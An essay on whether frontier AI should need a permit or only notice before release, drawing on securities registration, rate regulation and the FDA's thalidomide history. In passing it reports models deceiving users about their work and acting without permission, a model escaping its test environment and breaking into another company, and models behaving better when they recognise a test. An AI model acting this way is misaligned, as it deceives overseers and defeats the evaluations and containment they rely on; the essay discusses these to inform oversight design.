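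A permit law is more vulnerable to a free-speech challenge than a notify-and-halt law, but how much more depends on how the model is released. The speech argument is most persuasive for open-weight release, which resembles publishing a book, less so for a hosted service, and least for internal use. This would be awkward for regulators, because open-weight release is also where they most need to review models beforehand.

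### Rates that take effect if the regulator runs out of time

Congress has sometimes required a firm to prove its case but let it go ahead if the regulator didn't decide in time. Under the Mann-Elkins Act of 1910, the Interstate Commerce Commission could suspend a railroad's proposed rate increase for 120 days, and then for up to six more months, while it held a hearing. The railroad had to prove that the increase was just and reasonable. If the commission had not decided by the end of the suspension, the new rate took effect. The commission decided the first big cases in time, and in 1911 it refused increases the railroads had failed to justify.

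Section 205 of the Federal Power Act, which dates from 1935, works similarly for wholesale electricity. A utility normally gives 60 days' notice of a change, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can suspend it for up to five months. In September 2021 the commission's four members split evenly over new market rules from PJM, which runs the power grid in parts of 13 states. Because the commission made no decision, the burden of proof made no difference, and the rules took effect without a majority having found them justified.

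An AI law could copy utility rate regulation. The developer would file a safety case and could release the model after, say, five months unless the regulator had found the case inadequate. No model would wait indefinitely, and the regulator wouldn't have to prove danger. In rate regulation, however, the commission can order a utility to refund customers, with interest, if it later finds that an increase was unjustified. Withdrawing a hosted model is a partial equivalent of a refund. Open-weight models have no equivalent, so allowing release because the regulator hasn't ruled would be much riskier with these models.

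### Evidence that only the developer has

The developer holds most of the evidence about a model, whoever has the burden of proof. In September 2026 OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests. The blogger Zvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes the Wall Street Journal's account that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and that it would go ahead with a task without asking the user for permission. If OpenAI had wanted to release the model anyway, a regulator who had to prove it was dangerous would have needed to get those results from OpenAI.

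A law that requires developers to hand over test data must also prescribe the tests, because otherwise developers have a reason to avoid tests that might produce bad results. It must also cover every run, or a developer could repeat a test ten times and submit only the best result. The regulator must also be able to demand tests before it has evidence of danger, a power the US Environmental Protection Agency largely lacked under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976.

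A *presumption* is an assumption that the decision-maker must make until someone rebuts it. Congress could create a presumption that any model above a computing threshold is dangerous until its developer produces specified test results. Under the federal rules of evidence, a presumption normally shifts only the burden of production, so once the developer had filed the results, the regulator would still have to prove that the model is dangerous. That would suit a notify-and-halt regime, because the developer would have to submit evidence without having to prove safety.

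An *adverse inference* lets a decision-maker assume that evidence a party withholds would have hurt its case. American trade officials can draw one in anti-dumping cases when a foreign producer fails to cooperate with their requests for information. An AI regulator could do the same when a developer refused to hand over a test's results, but only if it knew the test existed, so developers would have to keep a register of the tests they run and records that nobody can alter undetected. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI has recommended tamper-proof storage for transcripts of its agents' activity, though its purpose was to help investigate incidents.

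Outsiders can also collect evidence inside the company. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, their access can include unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the assessment. He thinks this falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged in September.

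The terms also limit what the public will learn. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo is allowed to explain how these limits affect its conclusions. A regulator with only the published report might lack the evidence to defend a finding at a hearing, so a statute would need to entitle her to the full version.

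### Making developers justify themselves first

If developers have the evidence, the simplest solution may be to give them the burden of proof. *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (Malgieri and Pasquale, 2023) proposes that a high-risk AI system be unlawful until its provider has shown that it meets requirements for security, non-discrimination, accuracy, appropriateness and correctability. An earlier version of the argument, *From Transparency to Justification* (Malgieri and Pasquale, 2022), called this a presumption of unlawfulness.

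Malgieri and Pasquale argue that a regulator who has to find and prove each fault will miss many, because AI systems are opaque and developers often have far more money than the authorities that supervise them. Small fines don't help, they say, because companies treat them as a cost of doing business. They also argue that some injuries are too serious for compensation, and that a late ban harms people who have come to depend on a product. They cite the distress of users after Italy's data protection authority acted against Replika, a companion chatbot.

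They would publish the justification, or a summary of it, so that people affected by a system could challenge it. Licence fees could help pay for the regulator. They concede that the scheme may look unworkable when companies of every size use AI, so they suggest starting with the most troubling practices of the largest firms. For example, a provider might have to demonstrate fairness and accuracy once its system affected more than a million people.

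Most of the AI they have in mind makes or supports decisions about people in areas such as hiring, education and policing. A developer can compare such a system's error rates for different groups. Their point about resources applies at least as well to frontier models, but the dangers of those models are harder to measure.

The objection that nobody can prove a negative generally fails, because the law doesn't ask for certainty. Drug companies win approval without proving that a medicine never hurts anyone, and "not discriminatory" can be restated as a positive claim that error rates differ between groups by no more than a set amount. The objection has some force against the claim that no prompt will ever get a model to help make a pathogen, because a developer can try only a tiny share of the possible prompts.

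It is hard to show by testing that a model's failures are rare enough. If a system passes n independent trials without failing, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Ten thousand clean trials put the rate below 3 in 10,000, but a model that handles 100 million requests a day could still fail up to 30,000 times a day. To show a rate below one in 100 million, the developer would need about 300 million clean trials. Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher quoted in the forum post *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, likewise says that some problems may be too rare to appear in evaluations but common enough to occur in deployment. The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real requests, whereas an attacker will look for unusual ones.

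A law that puts the burden of proof on developers should require only claims that they can prove. For example, a developer can show that a team of a given size and skill, with a given level of access, spent six weeks trying to get pathogen instructions from the model and failed. The regulator then has to decide whether that is enough.

### Safety cases as proof

A safety case is an argument meant to lead from that kind of result to the conclusion that a model is safe enough. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapted the idea to AI and set out four kinds of argument, the first being that a model is totally unable to cause a catastrophe. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl and colleagues (2024) recommended safety cases for both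 government regulation and companies' own decisions, but thought more had to happen before they could substantially inform either.

Inability is the easiest of these arguments to support. The developer runs dangerous-capability tests, which measure whether a model can do something harmful when testers try hard to make it. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, once considered such tests sufficient for risks such as irreversible loss of control, because models then lacked the necessary abilities. That argument is becoming harder to make. A developer whose model has escaped its testing environment and broken into another company, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, can't claim that the model is unable to do so. The developer has to argue that its safeguards will hold or that the model won't misuse its abilities, and both are harder to test.

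Feakins and colleagues, who work in safety engineering, think that AI researchers use the term "safety case" without adopting enough of the method. In their view, the developer in a typical AI safety case argues that a model is safe because it found nothing wrong with the model at deployment. Aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made decisions throughout development that reduced the chance of harm. Tests such as firing birds at an engine are only one part of the argument that an aircraft is safe. A safety case without that history risks becoming "paper safety", a document used to approve what the company already meant to do. If Feakins and colleagues are right, a permit office should ask for records of how the developer trained a model as well as its final test results.

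Even a thorough safety case is an argument by one side. According to the forum post that quotes Clymer, framing the task as building an argument for safety may encourage motivated reasoning. A hearing can correct for this if the regulator has staff who can argue the other side.

Developers have begun to adopt the safety-case method themselves. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for good results.) It describes full safety cases as an aspiration and acknowledges that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express noted that the guidelines cover only this stage of training, not the deployment of a model inside or outside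 the company.

According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had by 18 November introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. An internal advisory group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. OpenAI therefore has to prove safety only to itself, whereas a permit regime would take that decision away from the company.

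### Models that recognise a test

Both capability tests and safety cases lose value if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to tell which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from tests and which from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.92 for a human baseline. Later that year, OpenAI and Apollo Research found that models took fewer covert, forbidden actions the more aware they were of being tested. These models are now old, but the problem remains. OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 recommend that developers track whether models recognise tests and set thresholds that block progress if they do so too often.

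Suppose the model with a 30% chance of being dangerous takes a test, with pass rates invented for this example. A safe model always passes. A dangerous model fails 80% of the time if it doesn't recognise the test, but if it does, it behaves well and passes.

| How often a dangerous model recognises the test | Chance of danger after a pass |
|---|---|
| Never | 7.9% |
| Half the time | 20.5% |
| Always | 30% |

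If the developer must prove safety to 90%, passing the test earns a permit only in the first row, so the developer has good reason to build tests that its model can't recognise. If the regulator must prove danger by a preponderance of the evidence, the model is released in all three rows, and the developer gains nothing from a better test. This is a strong reason to put the burden of proof on AI developers, and one that doesn't apply to drugs, because a drug can't recognise a clinical trial.

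However, if nobody can build a convincing test, a developer with a perfectly safe model will also fail to reach 90%, and the permit regime will become a ban. How often this would happen depends on whether other kinds of evidence can take the place of such a test.

Apollo's assessment of OpenAI will examine four claims: that training gave models no incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, that determined testing doesn't bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Only the second claim depends mainly on staged tests. Evidence for the first would be close to the evidence about development that Feakins and colleagues want.

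OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks exposed new kinds of failure that the company's pre-deployment evaluations had missed. The company paused access, built new evaluations from those failures, added monitoring and then restored limited access. A regulator could make a period of monitored internal use part of the proof required for release. But internal use would put others at risk if the model got out, so the developer should have to provide some proof that the model is contained before that use begins.

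## What securities registration shows

Since 1933, American law has let a company sell shares or bonds to the public 20 days after filing the required documents, unless the regulator finds that something in them is false or missing. Although this is legally a notify-and-halt regime, nearly every company waits for the regulator to clear its filing, much as it would if it needed a permit. AI legislators have a direct reason to study how this practice developed, because a 2026 plan would have an AI body report to the same regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

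### Twenty days to object

A company files a registration statement that describes its business, its finances and the securities it wants to sell. Section 8 of the Securities Act of 1933, codified as *Taking effect of registration statements and amendments thereto*, makes the statement effective on the twentieth day after filing, or earlier if the SEC agrees. Sales can then begin. If the company amends the statement before it takes effect, the 20 days start again unless the SEC consents to the amendment.

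Congress originally meant the 20 days to give investors time to inform themselves, according to the appeals court in *Peoples Securities Company Lb v. Securities and Exchange Commission*. The SEC also has to find any faults in that time if it wants to prevent sales altogether. It can issue a refusal order, which keeps the registration statement from taking effect, if the statement is visibly incomplete or inaccurate in a way that matters to investors. But it has to notify the company within ten days of filing and offer a hearing within ten days of that notice.

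The SEC can issue a stop order suspending a registration statement at any time, even after investors have bought the securities. It must find that the statement misstates a material fact or omits one that investors needed, and it must offer a hearing within 15 days of notifying the company. The order ends once the company has corrected the statement as the order requires.

The SEC can demand a company's books and question its officers under oath when deciding whether to issue a stop order. If the company refuses to cooperate, that refusal is itself sufficient grounds for the order. An AI law could apply the same rule to developers that withhold evidence.

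An early dispute exposed a gap in these powers. J. Edward Jones filed a registration statement in May 1935, and the SEC ordered a stop-order hearing because it suspected misstatements. Jones tried to withdraw the filing and the SEC refused, but in 1936 the Supreme Court held that he had a right to withdraw it before it took effect. A later court, in *Columbia General Investment Corporation v. Securities and Exchange Commission*, found its case different from Jones's and upheld the SEC's orders. An AI developer with the right that Jones won could withdraw its notice as soon as officials questioned it and keep using the model internally, so a statute would need to let the investigation continue after a withdrawal.

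The Act also forbids companies to tell buyers that the SEC has approved their securities. Under the U.S. Code's *Unlawful representations* (1933), nobody may treat the absence of a stop order as a finding that the registration statement is accurate or the investment sound. AI would need a similar rule, because otherwise a developer that released a model after hearing nothing from the government for 30 days could advertise it as government-reviewed, and its customers might take fewer precautions.

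### Orders and letters in the 1930s

Officials used their powers to halt offerings quite often at first. The table combines counts from the SEC's first (1935) and fourth (1938) annual reports. The SEC took over the Act from the Federal Trade Commission in September 1934. The percentages are shares of all statements filed.

| Date | Statements filed since 1933 | Withdrawn | Under a stop or refusal order |
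|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September 1934 | 1,093 | 153 (14.0%) | 49 (4.5%) |
| 30 June 1935 | 1,533 | 225 (14.7%) | 91 (5.9%) |
| 30 June 1938 | 3,740 | 578 (15.5%) | 153 (4.1%) |

In the ten months to June 1935, companies filed 440 registration statements and the number of orders in effect rose by 42, or about one for every ten filings. In the year to June 1938, companies filed 459 statements and the number of orders rose by only 10. These are net increases, since an order lapses once the company corrects its statement. By June 1938, companies had withdrawn nearly four times as many statements as were under an order, and some presumably withdrew because they expected an order.

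Two blog entries, *1940 Securities and Exchange Commission* (2013) and *1941 Securities and Exchange Commission* (2013), report 17 stop orders in the year ending June 1940 and 11 new proceedings the following year. Stop orders are now rare enough that one investigation can account for most of a year's total. In February 2014 the SEC opened proceedings against 20 supposed mining companies at once, suspecting that one lawyer secretly controlled them all. In November 2022 it opened a proceeding against American CryptoFed DAO, which wanted to register two crypto tokens.

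Orders became rarer partly because SEC examiners who found a fault could get it corrected by writing to the company and asking for an amendment. One utility group had reported surpluses of about $123 million. The SEC made it show the effect of its improper accounting, and the adjusted balance sheet had a deficit of $30 million. The sponsor of an investment trust sold nothing in the year after it had to disclose that an earlier plan of the same kind had taken $80,000 from the public and invested only $2,400 of it.

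The SEC said it did not judge whether any of these was a good investment. It relied on investors to read the corrected statement and stay away, which did not help people who had already bought. In one case the SEC issued a stop order against a company that had sold "endowment bonds", mainly to schoolteachers, and turned out to be insolvent. The order prevented sales in other states, but existing bondholders were likely to lose almost everything.

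### Why companies wait for clearance

A company can give up its right to have its registration statement take effect on the twentieth day after filing. It does this with a *delaying amendment*, a standard paragraph that keeps pushing back the legal filing date. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Delaying amendments*, the statement then takes effect only when the SEC declares it effective or 20 days after the company files a further amendment to restart the count. The company answers the staff's comments, revises the statement and asks the SEC to declare it effective.

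Companies adopted this practice early. The SEC counted 854 delaying amendments in the year to June 1938, nearly two for every statement filed.

Companies cooperate with SEC staff review partly because they fear a stop order. Public notice of a hearing would scare off investors and the banks selling the shares long before the SEC had proved anything. Buyers can also sue over false statements, so companies want experienced SEC staff to find errors first.

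Another reason is that a company wants to set its share price just before the sale, when it knows what investors will pay. Adding the price amends the statement, which would restart the 20-day wait unless the SEC consented, and the market could move in that time. SEC rules now let a company add the price after the statement takes effect, but normally only if the SEC has declared it effective. So a company that instead lets the statement take effect automatically on the twentieth day has to guess the price about three weeks ahead.

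The SEC can use its control over the date to obtain changes it might not win at a stop-order hearing. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, for example, it may refuse an early date if the company has made no genuine effort to write a concise and readable prospectus (the document that goes to investors), even though an unreadable prospectus isn't necessarily false.

The staff also take longer than the 20 days the Act allows. *Your Post-Shutdown IPO Roadmap* (Dunshee, 2025) puts the normal wait for first comments at 27 to 30 days, so the staff depend on companies agreeing to wait.

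The same thing could happen under an AI law with a short waiting period. Developers adjust models until shortly before release. If each change restarted a 30-day wait unless the regulator agreed otherwise, developers would need the regulator's goodwill to release anything, and the notice would work as a permit that no legislature had approved. Developers would also lack protections that a well-drafted permit law could include, such as a deadline for the decision and a hearing after a refusal. To avoid this, a legislature has to specify which changes restart the wait and give the regulator enough staff to finish its reviews on time.

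### When the SEC closed

A government shutdown suspends the SEC's reviews but not the 20-day rule. During the 2018–2019 shutdown, numerous companies removed their delaying amendments, and many put them back when the SEC reopened, according to *Government Shutdown Blues* (2025). Olshan's *SEC Updates Guidance for Issuers to Launch their IPOs* recounts that the staff had warned companies not to remove the amendments before dealing with material comments.

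The shutdown that began on 1 October 2025 lasted 43 days, long enough for companies to complete an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. MapLight Therapeutics, a biotech company, was the first to do so. On 6 October it removed its delaying amendment and fixed a price of $17 a share, which it had to keep for almost three weeks. The registration statement took effect over the weekend of 25 October, and trading began the following Monday. MapLight raised $258.9 million, including a private sale of shares. The shares ended their first week where they had started, according to Renaissance Capital's *US IPO Weekly Recap* (2025).

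Goodwin's *SEC Division of Corporation Finance Updates Guidance* (2025) reports that on 9 October the SEC's staff said they would not object if companies left out the final price. Navan, which sells travel software, filed with a price range the next day and raised $923 million at the end of the month. IFR's *Eight US IPOs poised to break through government shutdown* (2025) listed other planned offerings, including those by the airline Aeromexico and the aircraft maker Beta Technologies. Dunshee reported that two more clients of her law firm, Cooley, had priced IPOs by 6 November. The price rule had evidently been a serious obstacle, though companies also had no other way to go public while the SEC was closed.

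The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, said companies were "using the method Congress originally intended". Romanek, in *Historic IPO(s) Price During Government Shutdown*, thinks an IPO like MapLight's probably last happened in the 1930s, before delaying amendments existed. The SEC's count of 854 suggests it was in the first years of the Act.

However, these offerings are a poor test of going without review, because the SEC had already done much of the reviewing. MapLight had made its filing public on 19 September, which *IPO Prices After Registration Statement Effective Under 8(a)* (2025) takes as a sign that the staff had few comments left, if any. Navan's lawyers had worked with SEC reviewers to clear outstanding comments in the days before the shutdown, according to Cooley's *How Navan's IPO Stayed the Course* (2025). BillionToOne and Evommune first published their filings during the shutdown,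 but companies can submit drafts confidentially, so the staff may have read theirs beforehand.

The stock exchanges also kept unreviewed companies out. Nasdaq said it generally would not list an IPO unless the company had substantially completed the SEC's comment process before the shutdown. The New York Stock Exchange had published a similar policy in 2019. The exchanges, which are private businesses, still required companies to wait after the law had stopped doing so. Cloud providers or large corporate customers could do the same for AI by refusing models that no regulator had examined, though this would do little about open-weight models.

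Navan's shares fell 20% on the first day of trading (Temkin, 2025, *Navan IPO tumbles 20% after historic debut under SEC shutdown workaround*). In December the company announced a 39% rise in quarterly sales and marketing costs and the departure of its finance chief, and the price dropped to $12.90, about half the offer price. It later traded as low as $9.20. Investors have sued, alleging that the registration statement was misleading, according to *Navan, Inc*, a page by Glancy Law, a firm that represents plaintiffs. No court has upheld the claim, and shares in companies that went through the full process fall too. The case does show that investors kept the right to sue despite the shutdown. The SEC's staff had reminded companies of this in guidance reproduced in *Corp Fin Publishes Post-Shutdown Guidance on Registration Statements* (Morrison, 2025).

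According to the same guidance, companies filed more than 900 registration statements during the shutdown. Those without a delaying amendment could take effect after 20 days, while the rest were placed in a queue. Under a strict permit regime, all of them would have had to wait.

An AI regulator would also close in a shutdown, unless Congress funded it separately or exempted its staff. Under a permit regime, a developer waiting out the 43-day shutdown would have lost nearly all of the seven weeks for which a leading model typically stays ahead. Under a notify-and-halt regime with a 30-day waiting period, any developer that gave notice in the first 13 days of the shutdown could have released its model without an official having looked at it. Unlike MapLight, those developers might have had no earlier review to rely on.

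### States that judged the investment itself

Some American states went further than the SEC and required a permit that depended on the quality of the investment, a system called *merit review*. Kansas began it in 1911. Its bank commissioner, Joseph Dolley, could reject a company if he thought that its business plan was unfair to investors or that it did not promise them a fair return. By his own account, he approved fewer than 100 of roughly 1,500 applicants. By 1931 every state but Nevada had a securities law, though many were weaker than Kansas's.

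Dolley said that most of the applicants he turned away were frauds. In a 1991 history of the state laws, the legal scholars Jonathan Macey and Geoffrey Miller argued that he exaggerated the fraud and that small banks supported the laws because securities competed with them for savings. A refusal rate above 90% could mean that officials caught many swindlers or that they turned away many honest companies, and nobody can now examine the refused ventures to find out.

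The best-known mistake was in December 1980, when Massachusetts officials barred Apple from selling shares to individual investors in the state because they considered the price too high relative to Apple's earnings. The shares rose by about a third on their first day. By mid-1982 they had fallen to about half the offer price, so for a while the officials looked right, but anyone who held the shares for decades made very large gains. An SEC examiner would have had no grounds to object, because Apple had disclosed its earnings and its price.

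People remember that Massachusetts officials blocked Apple's stock offering, but not the bad offerings they kept out. Malladi argues that officials become too cautious when they expect to be judged in hindsight. The Apple case suggests that officials can also be faulted in hindsight for being too cautious, but only if the product they refused is sold elsewhere and succeeds. A national permit for AI would seldom allow such a comparison, so wrongful refusals would be harder to see. In 1996 Congress ended state merit review for shares listed on the main national exchanges.

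### Whether investors gained

In 1964 the economist George Stigler tried to measure whether the SEC had helped buyers of new shares. He compared large issues from the 1920s with issues from 1949 to 1955, tracking their prices relative to the whole market for up to five years. In both periods, these relative prices fell by about a fifth in the first year. Stigler concluded that registration had done little for the average investor.

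Irwin Friend and Edward Herman replied to Stigler in the same year, pointing out errors in his data and arguing that the later issues had done better, especially over several years. They also disputed his interpretation of the much narrower spread of results after the Act. Stigler thought the SEC had merely driven risky new companies out of the market, whereas his critics saw fewer disasters as a benefit.

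Comparing decades so far apart is a weak test, because depression, war and new accounting standards came between them. Carol Simon's 1989 study used a shorter interval, comparing issues from before the Act with issues from later in the 1930s. It also separated shares on the New York Stock Exchange from those on smaller exchanges. The Act made no clear difference to average returns on the New York exchange. On the smaller exchanges, buyers of shares in newly public companies had done badly before the Act and did markedly better after it. Returns varied less after the Act in both groups.

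Simon's results suggest that the Act helped most where private rules were weakest, because the New York exchange already required considerable disclosure from its companies. Paul Mahoney and Jianping Mei similarly found little sign that the new federal disclosures gave investors much new information about companies listed there in the 1930s. A similar pattern is plausible for AI, where a reporting law would change little at developers that already publish thorough test results, and the gains would come from those that publish the least.

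The narrower spread may be the most relevant finding. An investor can own a hundred companies, so the average matters more to her than the worst result. For frontier AI, the worst result matters most, so a rule that prevented disasters would be a success even if it didn't improve the average model. Stigler's explanation would still be a problem, because some risky companies may have turned to private sales, which the Act exempts. AI developers might likewise keep a risky model for internal use or release it abroad.

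States passed their securities laws in different years, so Ashwini Agrawal's 2013 study could compare companies in states that had just adopted one with companies in states that had not. This comparison filters out the effects of nationwide changes. After a law passed, companies paid higher dividends, issued more shares and grew. Investors apparently became more willing to supply money once the law protected them, so regulation can enlarge a market as well as restrict it. However, some of these states had merit review and others mainly punished fraud, and the overall result doesn't show which kind of law was responsible.

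None of these studies compares approval with a 20-day default. Stigler, Simon, and Mahoney and Mei examined federal regulation after companies had begun to file delaying amendments, while Agrawal examined states with and without a law. The studies are evidence about the effects of regulating securities, and only indirectly about whether a regulator's silence should block a sale.

### True statements and dangerous models

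The Securities Act requires companies to tell the truth about an investment, however bad it is. The insolvent bond company could in principle have ended its stop order by admitting that it was insolvent, and few people would then have invested. A developer whose model helps people make pathogens can't fix the danger by disclosing it. Some users would want the model for that reason, and the people they harmed would have had no chance to read the disclosure.

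An SEC examiner can also settle many disputes by looking at the company's books. No such record exists of everything an AI model might do, so an AI regulator would be trying to prove a prediction, and would probably need more than 20 days to do it. After a stop order, the developer would have to retrain the model or add safeguards, which takes longer than correcting a document.

Securities losses are also easier to repair. A buyer of Navan shares could lose at most the $25 she paid for each one, and if the registration statement proves false, a court can use the share price to calculate what the company owes her. This makes it reasonable to let sales begin when the SEC is closed or hasn't finished reading. The same default would be reasonable for an AI model whose likely harms are small enough for its developer to pay for, but not for one that might help cause mass deaths.

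## Industries that changed from one regime to the other

Securities registration has kept its 20-day rule since 1933. Other American products have switched from notice to permits or the reverse, so researchers can compare what happened before and after.

| Product | Earlier rule | Later rule |
|---|---|---|
| New drugs | From 1938, a company could sell 60 days after filing unless the regulator objected | From 1962, no sale without approval |
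| New industrial chemicals | From 1976, a company could start production 90 days after notice unless the regulator acted | From 2016, no production until the regulator has made a finding on risk |
| Field trials of engineered crops | From 1987, a permit for each trial | From 1993, notification for some crops and later for most |
| Futures contracts | Approval for each new contract | From 2000, an exchange can certify its own contract and list it the next business day |

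### How thalidomide stayed off the American market

Under the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, a company had to file evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. The company could start selling the drug if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not object within 60 days, a period the agency could extend to 180 days.

Frances Kelsey joined the FDA as a medical officer in August 1960. About a month later she received the application for thalidomide, a sedative that had been on sale in Europe since about 1957. In recollections that the agency has published, she says her supervisors gave it to a newcomer because they expected no trouble from a sleeping pill. Kelsey suspected that Merrell, the American applicant, had prepared a poor application because it thought approval was a formality. Many of the clinical reports were testimonials from doctors rather than proper studies.

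Kelsey could stop the drug without rejecting it, because a reviewer could declare an application incomplete and list what was missing. According to Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?*, she sent Merrell such a letter on 10 November 1960, just as her time ran out, which started another 60-day period. Merrell supplied more material, but the reviewers found more faults and the company had to resubmit. Kelsey recalled that reviewers had to be specific, and that it wasn't considered fair to save an objection for the next deadline.

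The delay gave evidence time to arrive from Europe. Early in 1961, Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* about patients who developed a painful tingling in their arms and feet after taking thalidomide for some time. European labels already warned of this, but the FDA's reviewers did not know. She asked Merrell for more proof of safety, and then for evidence about pregnancy, reasoning that a drug that harmed adults within months might also harm a fetus. Merrell was unwilling to run a pregnancy study and offered a warning label instead. Late in 1961, doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects, and in March 1962 Merrell withdrew its application.

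Kelsey stopped thalidomide under a notify-and-halt law, though people often use the story to argue for permits. The Cato Institute (2024), a libertarian think tank, points out that the FDA never rejected the drug and thinks the agency would probably have approved it eventually. Cato also quotes two drug researchers who believed that even the 1962 law would not have kept thalidomide off the market.

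The 60-day default, which let a drug go on sale unless the agency objected in time, made Kelsey's work riskier. On the 59th day, someone at the agency would check that a letter had gone out for any application that raised concern. Kelsey understood that one drug had reached the market because nobody noticed the date. In *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, the political scientist Seidman attributed America's escape from thalidomide to luck and to a dedication that no one designing a system should assume is typical.

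Thalidomide did reach American patients through clinical trials. The 1938 Act exempted drugs under investigation, and in practice nobody supervised the investigators. While its application was pending, Merrell distributed more than 2.5 million tablets to about 1,200 doctors, who gave them to about 20,000 patients. The doctors had no legal duty to tell patients that the drug was experimental. Kelsey recalled that the company told some doctors not to bother much with records, because the drug would soon be on sale. The company had sent her a list of only thirty or forty investigators, and she learned of the others after the drug was withdrawn.

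Counts of the harm from thalidomide in the United States differ. Seidman gives 624 patients reported as pregnant and ten deformed babies whose mothers had taken American supplies of the drug in the first three months of pregnancy. The Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* gives at least 207 pregnant patients, 17 of whom reported having deformed infants.

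An AI developer could exploit a similar exemption by giving an unreleased model to thousands of "testers". A law that exempts testing therefore needs to limit the number of users and require the developer to identify each one to the regulator.

### Peltzman's estimate of what the 1962 law cost

The Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962 ended automatic approval. They also required companies to prove that a drug worked and to submit their plans for human trials to the FDA.

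Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, asked whether patients were better off as a result. He counted new chemical entities, drugs with a single chemical formula that no company had sold before. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

Peltzman estimated how many new drugs there would have been without the amendments by fitting an equation to the years from 1948 to 1962. The equation predicted the number of new drugs from the number of prescriptions sold, spending on doctors and the stock of drugs already developed. For the years after 1962, it predicted about 41 new drugs a year. Peltzman attributed the whole shortfall from that prediction, about 25 drugs a year, to the amendments.

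Fewer new drugs would be no loss to patients if the missing ones didn't work. Peltzman reasoned that doctors would gradually stop prescribing drugs they found ineffective, so demand for useless drugs should fall in their first few years. Demand for drugs introduced in the years before 1962 had not fallen much, so he concluded that the law had little waste to prevent.

He estimated that patients lost $300–400 million a year in benefits from missing drugs, and about $50 million from weaker price competition. They saved at most $100–150 million by not buying ineffective drugs, and he thought the true saving was less than half of that. The net loss was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on the $5 billion that Americans spent on drugs each year.

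One of Peltzman's own checks supports the law more than his conclusion does. In the American Medical Association's drug reviews, he counted the drugs that might be ineffective or that offered no advantage over something cheaper. These made up 16 of 80 drugs (20%) from 1960–62 and 9 of 94 (just under 10%) from 1964–70. A difference that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. Peltzman thought this evidence too weak to establish an improvement, and he argued that the money at stake was small anyway.

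Peltzman's main estimate also leaves out unusually harmful and unusually beneficial drugs, which he analysed separately. Seidman reports that Peltzman found no significant gain in safety in that separate analysis and suggested accepting a higher risk of another thalidomide in return for faster medical advances. The possibility of a rare disaster is the main reason to regulate frontier AI, so an estimate based on ordinary drugs is of limited use in choosing between the two regimes.

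### Replies to Peltzman

At Senate hearings in 1973, FDA officials responded to Peltzman that the decline had begun before 1962, that the number of important new drugs had stayed about the same, and that they did not know how to put a dollar value on a child born without arms or legs. They were right about the timing, since introductions had dropped from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the amendments passed. But Peltzman's equation accounted for nearly all of that drop. He later replied that the FDA's judgments of importance were subjective, and that an unpublished version of its own list showed a statistically significant change.

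Other critics thought that something besides the law had reduced the number of new drugs. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, by Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, collects their explanations. Chemists may have already made the easiest discoveries in the 1950s. Safety testing had become more sophisticated and expensive, and companies might have adopted the new tests for their own protection. Thalidomide had also frightened doctors and drug companies, and the economist Stanley Lebergott argued that this would have reduced the number of new drugs even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing". Peltzman's equation includes none of these influences, so his estimate of the law's effect also includes theirs.

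Grabowski and colleagues therefore compared the United States with Britain, where scientists and companies faced most of the same changes. Britain introduced safety reviews before sale in 1963, but didn't require formal proof that a drug worked until 1971. The researchers calculated how many new drugs each country's industry discovered per dollar of research spending. By 1966–70, that number had fallen to about a sixth of its 1960–61 level in the United States and about a third in Britain.

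If the British decline shows what would have happened in America anyway, the amendments roughly doubled the cost of a new drug. The researchers' statistical estimates range from a 1.8-fold to a 2.3-fold increase. This effect explains only a little over a third of the total rise in cost.

Britain is an imperfect comparison because its rules became stricter too. British companies also developed drugs for sale in the United States, so American rules raised their costs. Both problems make the effect of the American law look smaller than it was.

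The pharmacologist William Wardell named particular drugs that British patients could get and Americans couldn't, and the FDA found his evidence harder to dismiss. The agency approved no new cardiovascular drugs between 1968 and 1972. FDA staff told Seidman that one official was responsible, and that he distrusted drug companies and thought there were enough drugs already. The 1938 law would have required him to find fault with each application in writing before its deadline, but after 1962 he could block a drug by withholding approval. In 1974 the head of the FDA's drugs bureau retracted earlier statements that American patients were missing nothing.

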